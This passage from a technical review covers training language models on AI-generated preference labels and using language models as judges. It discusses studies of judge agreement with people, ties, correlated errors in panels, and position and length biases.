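Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to repeat that step by letting the judge improve along with the policy. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. The model had written the text of the judging examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores matched human rankings.

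The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5 three times. The researchers averaged the scores and paired the best answer with the worst. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, but the score is now how much more likely the policy has become to write an answer than the starting model was:

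$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimizing the loss makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely relative to the rejected one $y_l$. The improved model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

| | Fine-tuned model | After one round | After two rounds |
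|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The judging improved by three points over two rounds, but the 1,630 examples that agreed with people had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the improvement came from human rankings rather than the loop. Answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the wins. In a blind check on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models, but that check doesn't separate length from quality either. The model gained little on mathematics and logical reasoning, which fits their view that the method mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows. They expected the gains to level off eventually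 but didn't run enough rounds to find out when.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) theoretically analyzes a version of self-rewarding with no written verdict, where the reward is the log probability the model assigns to its own answer. Because this rewards confidence, confident mistakes also score well. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the policy grades its answers against written criteria. Training worked considerably better when experts had tailored those criteria, in which case people contribute the criteria instead of thousands of labels.

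### UltraFeedback

Developers of open models had no large, general set of human preference labels to train on. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a preference dataset with labels from GPT-4 instead. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. This produced 340,025 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as in the largest human-labeled dataset in their comparison.

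Cui and colleagues put all four answers to an instruction in the same prompt, thinking this would keep GPT-4's scoring consistent. Even so, a preference pair built from scores can have a different winner from the one the judge would pick if asked to choose directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI judges.

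To check GPT-4's verdicts, three students compared 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from test sets. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with each other only 55–58% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%, since each verdict could be a win, loss or tie. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time.

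Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model using a reward model built from this data and other preference datasets. On 266 test pairs, the trained model's average win rate was 67.3% when GPT-4 judged and 64.3% when people judged. The two agreed less than these averages suggest, because their differences on individual test sets mostly canceled out. On one of the three test sets, the win rate was 61.0% with GPT-4 judging and 46.3% with people judging, while on another it was 57.1% with GPT-4 and 68.1% with people.

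UltraFeedback has stayed in use long after the models in it became obsolete. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) used it as training data, with GPT-4o rewriting its instructions to make the preference pairs more useful.

### Better feedback or a better teacher?

Many open models of this period first learned to imitate answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then trained on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the second step mostly made up for the weak answers used in the first.

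"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" compared three versions of several open base models, using a fixed set of prompts. The first version was trained on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. The second was trained on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%, which usually raised its win rate by more than ten points. The third was trained only on GPT-4's answers, and it matched or beat the version with AI feedback for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

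Their explanation is that preference training is limited to the answers in its pairs. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, they compared a teacher whose answers were typically around the 80th percentile for quality with a student around the 40th. Preference training improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more, because the student rarely produced an answer as good as the teacher's for the judge to reward.

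GPT-4 both labeled the training pairs and judged the final results. Sharma and colleagues saw this as an advantage for AI feedback, since the policy was trained on the same preferences used to test it. But the setup could equally favor imitation. A model trained to copy GPT-4's answers will write like GPT-4, and if GPT-4 favors its own style as a judge, it will rate that model higher for reasons unrelated to quality. The study had no human evaluation that could settle this.

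The objection applies to some of Lee and colleagues' results. Their summarization baseline had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to the users' own 79% of the time. Imitating summaries by PaLM 2 Large might have worked as well as learning from its preferences, but Lee and colleagues report no policy trained that way. A stronger teacher can't explain the helpfulness result in which a model improved by judging its own answers, however. The objection also doesn't affect the tie between AI and human labels, because the policies trained on each started from the same baseline.

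Sharma and colleagues also limited their claim to AI feedback. People find it easier to compare two good answers than to write one, so human preferences can teach a model things that human-written examples don't. A language model writes a good answer easily, and comparing two may even take more computation because it has to read both.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a rebuttal, although it is not a direct reply. The researchers removed the answers in UltraFeedback that came from models as strong as the ones they wanted to train. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the best remaining answers lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it on the same answers as preference pairs raised the score slightly, to 64.5. A model can therefore learn something from the difference between two answers that it could not learn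 by imitating either one.

In a simpler experiment, a Llama model that used about six bold headings per answer was trained on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two. Afterward it averaged 81 headings per answer and turned nearly every word into one. Imitating the three-heading answers had reduced the number to about four. Preference training evidently pushes a model well beyond its examples toward whatever the labels consistently favor. That is useful if the labels favor quality, but it could also amplify a judge's small, steady preference for some surface feature.

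Geng and colleagues then tested whether the judge was needed. They started from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that documents its use of AI labels. For its preference step, strong models answer 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scores the answers, and the top-scoring answer becomes the preferred one in each pair. Geng and colleagues replaced these pairs with ones made without a judge. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family and always labeled the larger model's answer as better. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks.

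This supports preference training but weakens the case for expensive AI labels, at least for small models and standard benchmarks. However, developers can't use model size to tell which of two answers from the same model is better, and they need that comparison when the policy is learning from its own answers.

### Cost, and mixing AI labels with human ones

Lee and colleagues based their cost estimate on GPT-4's 2023 prices. A summary comparison took 830 tokens of input at 3 cents per thousand and 61 tokens of written reasoning at 6 cents per thousand, and the swapped order doubled the bill:

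$$2 \times \left(\frac{830}{1000} \times \$0.03 + \frac{61}{1000} \times \$0.06\right) \approx \$0.06$$

The estimated cost of a human label is $0.67, assuming a person reads 304 words at 11 cents per 50 words. The estimate leaves out the costs of training the labelers, hiring experts and setting up the judge.

According to Geng and colleagues, Tülu 3's AI labels cost about $10,000, or less than 4 cents per prompt for scores on several answers. One human comparison per prompt, at $0.67 each, would have cost about $180,000. AI labels are cheaper than human labels, but if Sharma and colleagues are right, an AI-written answer is sometimes an even cheaper alternative.

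Because AI labels are cheaper than human ones, it is attractive to buy many AI labels and a few human ones. Pooling the two has had mixed results. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a summarization policy trained on both kinds beat the baseline 71% of the time, while one trained only on human labels beat it 74% of the time, a difference that isn't statistically significant. They suggested, but did not test, using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then refining with human labels.

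When Cui and colleagues added human-labeled datasets to UltraFeedback, their reward model's average accuracy on four tests of human preference rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Almost all of the gain came from the three tests that shared sources with the added data. On the fourth, which neither version of the model had trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The reward model learned about the particular groups of people who supplied the human labels, but apparently little about human preferences in general.

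Another option is to use the human labels to improve the judge, as Yuan and colleagues did with their 1,630 judging examples. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in which a weak model learns from a labeled dataset and then labels a much larger unlabeled one. It argues that for some tasks, the most capable models don't give much better feedback than weaker ones.

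Researchers can also use human labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge prefers a new model's answers in 60% of 100,000 comparisons, and people label a random 1,000 of them. In that sample, the judge prefers the new model 62% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the new model's win rate by about seven points, and the corrected rate is 53%. This is better than using the human figure of 55% alone, because the judge's results show that the sample favored the new model slightly more than the full set did.

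Training on AI labels is harder than using them to estimate a win rate, because a single average correction isn't enough. A judge may score short factual answers accurately but long essays too highly, so the correction has to vary with the answer. Liu and colleagues describe work by Xia and colleagues (2026) that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with limited, high-quality human data and proves conditions under which the result recovers human preferences. Liu and colleagues add that many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

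Direct RLAIF has moved to stronger judges. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the reward comes from a model that reasons at length before judging. The model can score one answer, compare two or rank a list, and developers can show it a reference answer when they have one.

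## Language models as judges of open-ended answers

Lee and colleagues wrote a separate judging prompt for each task, but a general-purpose judge uses one prompt for almost any request, from a travel blog to a question about monetary policy. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known prompts and the first systematic comparison of such a judge with human judges.

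Their prompt for comparing two answers tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the model not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names, though this instruction doesn't fully work. The judge must write a short explanation and then give its verdict as a code: A, B, or C for a tie. The user's question and the two answers follow, with markers at the start and end of each answer. A program then searches the judge's output for the code.

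The layout of the prompt can affect how well a model judges. In conversations with a follow-up question, Zheng and colleagues first gave GPT-4 the two rounds in separate prompts, and it sometimes confused which assistant had written what. In one case, the user asked for a concrete plan for "your second example." GPT-4 looked up the second example in the other assistant's list and marked down the answer that had followed the instruction. Showing both complete conversations in one prompt greatly reduced such mistakes. Weak models can also struggle to give their verdict in the required format. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, gave verdicts that the program couldn't read in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt.

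Prompts also differ in their rules for ties. One in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows a tie only if the answers are "truly indistinguishable." This rule probably makes ties rarer, and agreement figures depend heavily on the number of ties.

### Pairs, single scores and reference answers

Pairwise comparison makes small differences between answers easier to see, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. Six answers to one question make 15 pairs, or 30 calls to the judge if it sees each pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses 650 questions with six answers each and so needs 19,500 verdicts, whereas scoring each answer once would take 3,900. Developers need fewer verdicts if they compare each model only with a shared baseline model.

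Scoring each answer on its own takes one call per answer, and developers can add a new model later without judging the old ones again. But two answers of slightly different quality often get the same score. Zheng and colleagues also expected scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when developers replace the judge with a newer model.

Scores and pairwise comparisons often contradict each other, as *Peering Through Preferences* found. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports answers that win a direct comparison despite a lower score, and pairwise verdicts that form a loop, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. Most of the pairwise inconsistencies it found involve ties, for example when X ties with Y and Y ties with Z but X beats Z. These are less worrying than loops, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

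A judge forced to choose between two answers can also pick a winner when it would score them almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10. When asked to choose between the same answers, it still picked winners, and on many questions where the scores were nearly equal, its choice changed when the researchers asked again.

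*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested what happens when a worse answer gains an irrelevant feature that the judge is biased toward. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on single scores. The result supports using single scores as training rewards, although some of their robustness may come from being too coarse to reflect small changes, including real improvements.

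When a question has a known answer, developers can include it in the prompt, which makes the judge's task more like matching answers than judging by taste. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three experts graded the same 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. Pairs of experts agreed with an average kappa of 0.80, and the best models agreed with the experts at 0.81. One of the best was Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, so this format doesn't require the largest judges.

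Some tasks, such as writing a travel blog, have no reference answer, and where one exists, it helps only if the judge sticks to it. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether answers to trivia-style questions contained the reference answer. Its kappa with people was 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 of a simple program that searched for the reference text. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge, and telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.73. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse, so a prompt tuned for one judge may not suit another.

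### GPT-4 against 58 people

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers call these voters experts, but they were not specialists in each question's subject.

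GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted it as a tie. They then calculated agreement both with and without ties, with these results for the first question of each conversation:

| | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Claude v1 and a person | 54% | 85% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

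The abstract's "over 80% agreement" comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. Excluding them reduces the number of votes from 1,343 to 859 for GPT-4, and from 1,341 to 648 for Claude v1, because Claude's verdict often changed with the order of the answers. The two judges then look equally good, although GPT-4 reached a usable verdict far more often. A judge can score higher on this kind of measure if it is undecided whenever the choice is hard.

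With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with a person three percentage points more often than a second person did. On the follow-up questions, people agreed with each other slightly more often (67%) than with GPT-4 (66%). Even a real lead could come from matching the majority opinion, as explained earlier.

Zheng and colleagues therefore also measured how often the majority's verdict matched an individual's, which is the highest agreement any judge could reach. The rate was 81% with ties and 90% without. That limit is probably slightly too high because each person's own vote seems to count toward the majority, but GPT-4's 66% agreement is well below it.

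When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably missed something the first time. But the researchers didn't show anyone an equally fluent argument against a vote that matched GPT-4's, so the experiment can't show whether people were swayed by better reasons or by persuasive writing.

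### Why 80% agreement says little about close calls

Even with ties excluded, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most lopsided. Many comparisons were easy. LLaMA-13B, for example, had not been trained to hold a conversation, and when asked how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, it repeated almost the same phrase three times.

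The overall agreement rate therefore depends partly on which models are compared. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of close pairs and 98% of lopsided ones. Its overall agreement is 84% if half the pairs are close, but about 76% if four-fifths are. Developers usually want to compare a new model with a rival of similar strength, or two answers from the same policy, so the 70% figure is the relevant one. If the two verdicts are equally common, 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.40.

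There is a good argument that close calls matter less than this suggests, at least for rankings. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, start from the Bradley-Terry model. If $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between two texts, the log probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by exactly that amount:

$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$$

When two texts differ in quality by only 0.2, the better one has a 55% chance of being preferred, so a verdict for the other is hardly surprising and does little damage to a ranking. With a gap of 3, that chance rises to 95%, and a wrong verdict is strong evidence that the judge is at fault. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people exactly 60% of the time and differed only in where their errors fell. The rankings got worse as more of the errors fell on pairs with large gaps.

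They also had six small models rank 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. Across the 12 results, how consistently a model judged close pairs when the order changed correlated only weakly (0.25) with how well its ranking matched people's. Consistency on pairs with large gaps correlated much more strongly (0.90). Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the readability pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but its final ranking was about as good.

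This supports using an unsteady judge to rank texts of widely varying quality, but Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more when leaderboards compare models of similar strength. The argument is even weaker for training labels, because the policy's answers to a prompt are often close in quality and each verdict affects what the policy learns.

### Twenty-one newer judges

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected answers. They measured agreement with the labels, repeated the same judgments to see whether verdicts changed, and tested separately for bias. The 118 runs produced about 541,000 judgments. Every judge used the same pairwise prompt, and the researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so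 the results may understate what some of these models can do.

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found raw agreement of 79% to 85% and kappa of 0.38 to 0.51, excluding only the pairs that people called ties. GPT-4 had also reached 85% in 2023, but that figure excluded GPT-4's own ties and inconsistent verdicts.

Eleven of the 21 judges changed rank by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, falling 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, although the abstract gives the drop as 14. GPT-oss 120B ranked twelfth on MT-Bench and third on RewardBench.

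Some of this movement is noise, because MT-Bench barely separates the judges. Neighboring judges differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, and with 2,391 comparisons the sampling error of each kappa is roughly 0.015. Llama 3.3 70B and Minimax M2.7 are 12 places apart on MT-Bench, but their kappas differ by only 0.035. On JudgeBench they differ by 0.43 in the opposite direction, which is far too much to be noise. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released almost two years apart, have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45 and 0.46) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.31 and 0.61). People's preferences on MT-Bench are apparently too noisy, or too easy to roughly predict, to show this improvement.

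### Does chance explain the low kappas?

Norman and colleagues call the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation." On MT-Bench it was 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and they conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell answers apart. The formula for kappa shows how large the gap should be if chance is the only cause:

$$p_o - \kappa = \frac{p_e\,(1-p_o)}{1-p_e}$$

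If raw agreement is 85%, the gap is 15 points with two equally common verdicts and 7.5 points with three. Neither is close to the gap the paper reports.

The likely explanation is that the raw figure leaves out ties, as mentioned earlier, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose people call a quarter of the pairs ties, while the judge never does and picks each side equally often. If the judge matches people on 85% of the pairs they decided, it matches them on only 64% of all pairs. Chance agreement is 37.5%, so kappa is 0.42, well within the reported range. Working backward from a kappa of 0.48, with chance agreement of one third, gives raw agreement of about 65%, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023 with ties counted.

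RewardBench provides a check because its labels include no ties. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94.0% of them. With two balanced verdicts, that should give a kappa of 0.88, and the paper reports 0.879. Most of the deflation on MT-Bench therefore seems to come from how the paper handles ties rather than from chance.

The paper also states that balanced labels raise the agreement expected by chance, which is backward, since lopsided labels are what raise it.

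A kappa near 0.5 isn't a poor result on this benchmark either, since the 63% agreement between people corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. Today's judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, as Zheng and colleagues concluded in 2023. But Norman and colleagues show that a headline figure of 85% can leave out how much of the disagreement lies in ties. The pattern persists in *MindTailor* (2026), where three judges comparing emotional-support replies agreed with each other 66–76% of the time with ties counted and 82–91% without.

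A judge doesn't always give the same verdict when asked the same question again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked each of three judges the same MT-Bench questions three times. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Turning off random sampling makes a judge's verdicts repeatable, but on a summarization test it didn't make any judge more accurate. Taking the majority verdict from three runs raised accuracy on that test by one to three points.

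### Judges trained for the task

The judges described so far are general models given a suitable prompt, but developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of judging. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. The fine-tuned model only had to classify each pair of answers as A, B or a tie, without writing an explanation or a verdict code, so it no longer produced unreadable verdicts. It agreed with visitors 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, close to GPT-4's 87%, but only 56.8% of the time when ties were included, compared with 64% for GPT-4.

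Newer recipes also train judges to avoid particular mistakes. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge in three stages. The judge first learns from examples that include explicit criteria and reasoning, then learns to prefer sound verdicts over ones swayed by length, order or formatting. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for giving single scores consistent with its pairwise choices. On one test, this training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's raw agreement with human labels from 69.6% to 76.8%, compared with 72.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, a general model nine times as large. Leaving out any of the three stages lowered the result.

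Other developers train judges to reason before they decide. *CAMEL* (2026) describes several such judges, including EvalPlanner and J1. EvalPlanner writes a plan for the evaluation and carries it out before giving a verdict. J1 is trained with reinforcement learning to set out criteria and write its own reference answer.

Trained judges may do poorly outside their training data. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an earlier trained judge, JudgeLM-7B, reached 78.0% on its own test set but 66.8% on the human-labeled one, below a general model of similar size that wasn't trained to judge. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that specialized judges, including some with 70 billion parameters, don't consistently beat general models. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes most of them as too limited for general use. Training a judge is more attractive when a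 developer needs millions of verdicts of one kind and has good labels to train it on.

### Panels of several models

A panel combines verdicts from several models by majority vote or averaging. Verga and colleagues used three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Together they cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo, and they agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on all three question-answering datasets. The panel's kappas were 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4.

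Much of that advantage came from one dataset on which GPT-4 did poorly and Haiku alone had a kappa of 0.75. The panel beat its best member by about 0.01 on that dataset and by less on a second, and scored below Haiku on the third. The panel did better at reproducing Chatbot Arena's ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for its best members and 0.82 for GPT-4.

Majority voting works well when judges make different mistakes. If their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then $k$ judges carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

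$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labeled. The average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6 ($1/\bar\rho$). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

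The best single judge in that study matched the panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. But Kohli identified the best judge from the same results, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which one to pick. The task is also classification rather than a choice between open-ended answers, although a test on RewardBench gave a similar figure of two effective votes.

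Using stronger judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. This made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. When one erred, the others often did too, so a unanimous verdict was less reassuring than it seemed.

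More independent judges are not always more accurate, however. Five small open models, each given two prompts, produced ten judgments per pair. These were worth 3.75 independent judges on the same pairs, but their majority was right only 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the three strong models. Mixing strong and weak judges gave the most independent evidence but not always the best verdicts. The mixed panel scored 91.5% on RewardBench, below the three strong models, but 71.3% on a set of safety comparisons, above their 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method on a small set of trusted labels before using it on new data.

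Shared errors also affect the statistics of a leaderboard, because ten judges voting on the same 100 pairs do not provide 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, treating every vote as independent made one set of answers look significantly better, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

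## How answer order and length sway a judge

A vote by a panel of judges can cancel out mistakes that its members make independently, but not a preference they share. The two most studied shared preferences are position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers even when they are no better.

### Swapping two answers

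The standard test for position bias is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders. The judge should pick the same answer both times. Zheng and colleagues made the test hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, so that the two answers were very similar.

| Judge (2023) | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
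|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Claude v1 was biased partly toward the name "Assistant A," which the prompt gives to the first answer. Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2% and made it lean toward the second answer instead. GPT-4's results hardly changed.

These figures are close to a worst case, because a judge that finds no difference in quality between two answers has little besides their order on which to base a verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, likewise describes position bias as strongest when the answers are close in quality. Difficulty also matters. The 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in this way changed an average of 9.9% of their verdicts after a swap on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, compared with 17.3% on the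 harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, while the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which gets nearly all of JudgeBench right, fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

If a judge sees every pair of answers in both orders, it should pick the first answer half the time unless it is biased by position. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance from that even split. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004, GPT-5.4 at 0.083 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125.

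The larger figures may be twice what the definition implies. Let $f_1$ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first position in both orders, and $f_2$ the share on which it picks the second position both times. Without ties,

$$P(\text{first}) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = f_1 + f_2$$

The bias therefore can't exceed half the flip rate. Qwen's flip rate was 18.9%, which allows a bias of at most 0.095, but the paper reports 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash's flip rate was 12.2%, which allows at most 0.061, but its reported bias is 0.125. The published values may be $f_1 - f_2$, without the division by two. If so, the ranking of judges wouldn't change, but Qwen would have picked its favored position about 60% of the time, not 69%.

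Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1 when given the same prompts again. A repeatable judge can still have position bias, because a repeat test keeps the answers in the same order and any bias pushes the verdict the same way each time. A judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict after a swap about as often as Qwen, on 18.1% of pairs, but its position bias was only 0.020 and its repeatability was 0.888. Much of its inconsistency was noise, which a majority vote over several runs would reduce. Voting would not help Qwen unless some runs swapped the answers.

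Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated the effect of answer order from random variation by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the changes that happened anyway. Qwen3.8-27B changed 14.8% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped and 8.9% when the same prompt was repeated, so order accounts for about 6 changes per 100 verdicts. On the same 439 pairs, order accounted for 37 changes per 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and between 1 and 6 for the five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

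Position bias has clearly fallen on that test, but results from one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs on which order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned toward the second summary, although in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it had favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Correcting for a fixed first-place advantage could therefore make the bias worse on a task where the judge favors the second answer.

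Testing a judge on pairs of identical answers can miss position bias. The 2023 judges always called such pairs a tie, but still did badly when the answers differed slightly. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used identical pairs to test five judges, measured a position bias of at most 0.04, and called it negligible.

### Averages, ties and random order

Developers who have a model judge each pair of answers in both orders can combine the results by averaging the model's probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, or by calling a tie unless both verdicts agree, as Zheng and colleagues did.

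| Probability that X is better | X first | X second | Average | Tie unless both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 95% | 70% | 82.5%, X wins | X wins |
| Pair 2 | 90% | 45% | 67.5%, X wins | Tie |
| Pair 3 | 70% | 30% | 50%, tie | Tie |

The methods differ on the second pair. The judge strongly preferred X in one order and barely preferred the other answer in the reverse order, and only the average uses that difference in strength. But the average slightly understates the preference for X. If being first adds a fixed amount to an answer's log odds and being second subtracts the same amount, the judge's underlying preference for X is 73%, not 67.5%.

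Averaging requires probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't supply, so the tie rule is common. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. Both methods double the number of calls to the judge.

Removing the bias doesn't necessarily make a judge much more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues tried averaging on eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. These models had position excesses of 8 to 24 per 100, despite a prompt to ignore the order. Averaging changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly more than noise.

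Recording a tie when a judge's verdict flips with answer order can appear to make the judge less accurate. Soumik tested this rule on 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. A tie always counts as wrong, whereas a single call in random order is right on half of the flipped pairs. The loss should therefore be about half the flip rate, which suggests that order changed about 22% of GPT-4o's verdicts. Developers building a training set could drop the flipped pairs, which would leave them with less data but add no wrong labels.

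On MT-Bench, where people called many pairs ties, the same rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them from 63.5% to 68.2%. A more detailed prompt helped more. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, again in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. Its verdicts were also more consistent, so the share of ties fell from 32.8% with the simple prompt to 12.5%. But the same method cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%.

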